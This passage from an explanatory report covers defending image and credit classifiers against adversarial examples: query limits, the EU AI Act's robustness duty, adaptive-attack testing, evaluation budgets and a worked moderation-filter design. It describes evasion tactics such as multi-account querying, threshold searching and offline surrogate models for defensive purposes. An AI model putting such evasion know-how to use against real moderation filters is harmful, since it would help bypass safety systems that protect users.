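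According to the table's entry on query limits, they may not stop attacks that need few requests or that run on an offline copy of the model, and operators should also watch for people who spread requests over several accounts. The hardening entry still lists defensive distillation, although Boundary Attack defeated that method in 2017 and Vassilev and colleagues cite a white-box attack that also defeated it. No entry specifies the right query limit or number of decimal places, so operators have to find those through their own tests.

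Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, which the article says include inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The article doesn't require any particular defence or level of robust accuracy.

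The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A social network's image filter is generally not on the list, so the NIST and MITRE recommendations remain voluntary for its operator.

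### A test that the defence could fail

Many defences looked strong until someone seriously tried to break them. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences with attacks adapted to each. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that whoever proposes a defence should also try to break it, though they acknowledge that this is slow and difficult. *RobustBench* invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

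Ali and colleagues propose five checks for stateful detectors: false alarms, attacks measured in ℓ∞, random restarts, several realistic perturbation budgets, and an attack designed to avoid detection. Most of these are useful for other defences too. The table adds further checks that past failures justify:

| What to test | What happened when designers left it out or tested it too little |
|---|---|
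| An attack adapted to the defence | Pendulum nearly doubled Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine |
| A score-based attack, even if white-box attacks fail | Square Attack broke a digit classifier whose masked gradients had misled a white-box attack |
| A label-only attack | AAA, DLD, RLS and GCD change the scores but leave the decision boundary where it was |
| Both distances and several budgets | QPA's designers tested mainly in ℓ2, and ordinary Square Attack in ℓ∞ succeeded on about a third of images |
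| Restarts | ten runs of an attack on AdvQDet succeeded on nearly twice as many images as one run |
| Several accounts | Square Attack got past the 2019 detector with an average of two accounts |
| A transfer attack | Ali and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested stateful detectors this way |
| False alarms on similar honest inputs | AdvQDet matched most images of one speed-limit sign with other classes |

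The tester should first run each attack on the undefended model. The annealing attack in the DLD tests did poorly even without a defence, so its failures are weak evidence that DLD works. If a defence uses random noise, the tester should also try an attack that averages the answers to repeated queries.

Success rates alone can mislead when attacks use different numbers of queries. Suppose an attack on filter A succeeds on 20 percent of pictures and uses 500 queries on each, while an attack on filter B succeeds on 30 percent and uses 5,000. With 50,000 queries, a spammer can try 100 pictures against A and get 20 through, or try ten against B and get three through. B is the better defence against this spammer, but A is better against someone who needs one particular picture to pass and can make 5,000 queries. A fair test therefore gives attackers the same total budget, including accounts, flagged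 queries and waiting time as well as money, and reports the success rate at several budgets.

The sample also has to be large enough. If an attack fails on all 100 test images, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.3 percent takes about 1,000 images. Measuring false alarms takes far larger samples. A detector that raises none on 10,000 legitimate queries could still have a false alarm rate of 0.03 percent, which is 3,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives 10 million queries a day. The legitimate queries used in the test should come from the operator's own traffic, because a set of varied test photographs may contain nothing like a customer's camera feed.

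Vassilev and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together and plotting one against the other. If one defence beats another on both, the operator can reject the weaker one. Otherwise the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does in that service.

### An image-moderation service

Suppose a social network receives a million pictures a day, uses a filter to find sexual images, and also sells the filter to other websites. Attackers may be uploaders on the network, uploaders on a customer's site, or customers themselves.

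Most published defences would address only part of this problem. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in an IBM software library either filter inputs or change the model. They argue that a defence should hinder the attacker at every step, which also gives the operator time to react. For the network, this could mean the following:

- **Scores.** The network's reviewers see exact scores. Customers receive scores to two decimal places so that they can set their own thresholds, and agree not to pass them on. Uploaders learn only whether the network has published or held the picture, and which rule applies. EU law already entitles them to a reason for a removal, but not to a score.
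- **Thresholds.** The network publishes pictures that score below 0.6 and holds those at 0.9 or above. A person reviews those in between. Uploaders get the same message for every held picture.
- **Flags.** The network counts held pictures per person across linked accounts. After seven in 30 days, a person checks all of that uploader's new pictures before publication. Flags that a reviewer overturns don't count.
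- **Customers' users.** Each query from a customer includes an anonymous number for the uploader, so that the network can count flags for that user without restricting the whole site.
- **Logs.** For each picture, the network records the time, account, model version, exact scores, decision and a salted fingerprint. It deletes fingerprints after a day. It keeps held pictures for 30 days in case of an appeal.

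The review band catches many pictures that an attacker has altered only enough to cross the 0.9 threshold. An attacker can instead search for the 0.6 boundary, but this usually requires changing the picture more, and every failed attempt adds a flag. By the earlier estimate, even the version of RayS designed to avoid flags would collect seven after about 28 uploads. After that, the reviewers' pace would limit the speed of the search.

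Restarting the search the next day doesn't clear the flags, because the network keeps the count of flags longer than it keeps the fingerprints. The count reveals much less about a user than stored pictures would. If the filter wrongly holds one innocent picture in 1,000, an honest user would collect seven flags after about 7,000 uploads in a month, and a quick review would remove them.

If 0.5 percent of uploads fall in the review band, reviewers have 5,000 pictures a day to check. At a minute each, this takes about ten people working eight-hour days. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied already sends uncertain cases to analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that 100 of 4,600 such cases were adversarial examples. This shows that a review band can catch real attempts, but the count excludes any that got past the detector with a confident wrong answer.

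The network could also run a second, adversarially trained model and have a person check any picture that only this model flags. The second model's extra mistakes would then take up reviewers' time but would not directly remove honest pictures. The phishing case gives some support for combining models. According to MITRE ATLAS, the altered logos fooled the model that compared a site's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the sites. However, an attacker can design a picture to fool both models. If the two models disagreed on 1 percent of uploads, the network would also need about 21 more reviewers, so it should measure the disagreement before adopting the second model.

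This design does little against someone who builds a good copy of the filter elsewhere and uploads only the finished picture. The network can limit the damage by letting users report pictures and using confirmed reports to retrain the filter.

### When users are owed scores or reasons

A lender can't hide as much. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. If a score from a credit-reporting agency contributed to the rejection, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose that score. If the applicant at (1, 1) learns that income was the main reason and length of employment the second, they know roughly which way to move. The reasons are meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

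The lender should therefore focus more on controlling the inputs than on hiding the answers. It can check income against payslips and confirm employment with the employer, so that applicants can't get approved with invented figures. Neither law gives applicants the right to test unlimited hypothetical figures, so the lender can restrict its online calculator or have it return a broad estimate. It shouldn't use noisy or misleading scores, because two identical applicants could get different decisions, or one could get a false reason.

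When a doctor uses a model's score on a scan to decide whether a patient needs further tests, distorting that score to confuse an attacker could harm the patient. Flagging near-identical queries would also cause many false alarms, since neighbouring slices of one CT scan look almost the same. But the hospital has few users and knows who they are, so it can require individual accounts, log every query and have a doctor check the scan as well as the score.

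Adversarial training would make this model less accurate too. If its error rate rose as much as in the CIFAR-10 comparison, from 4.5 to 6.7 percent, it would misread about 22 more scans in every 1,000. The hospital would have to weigh that harm to its patients against an attack that may never happen.
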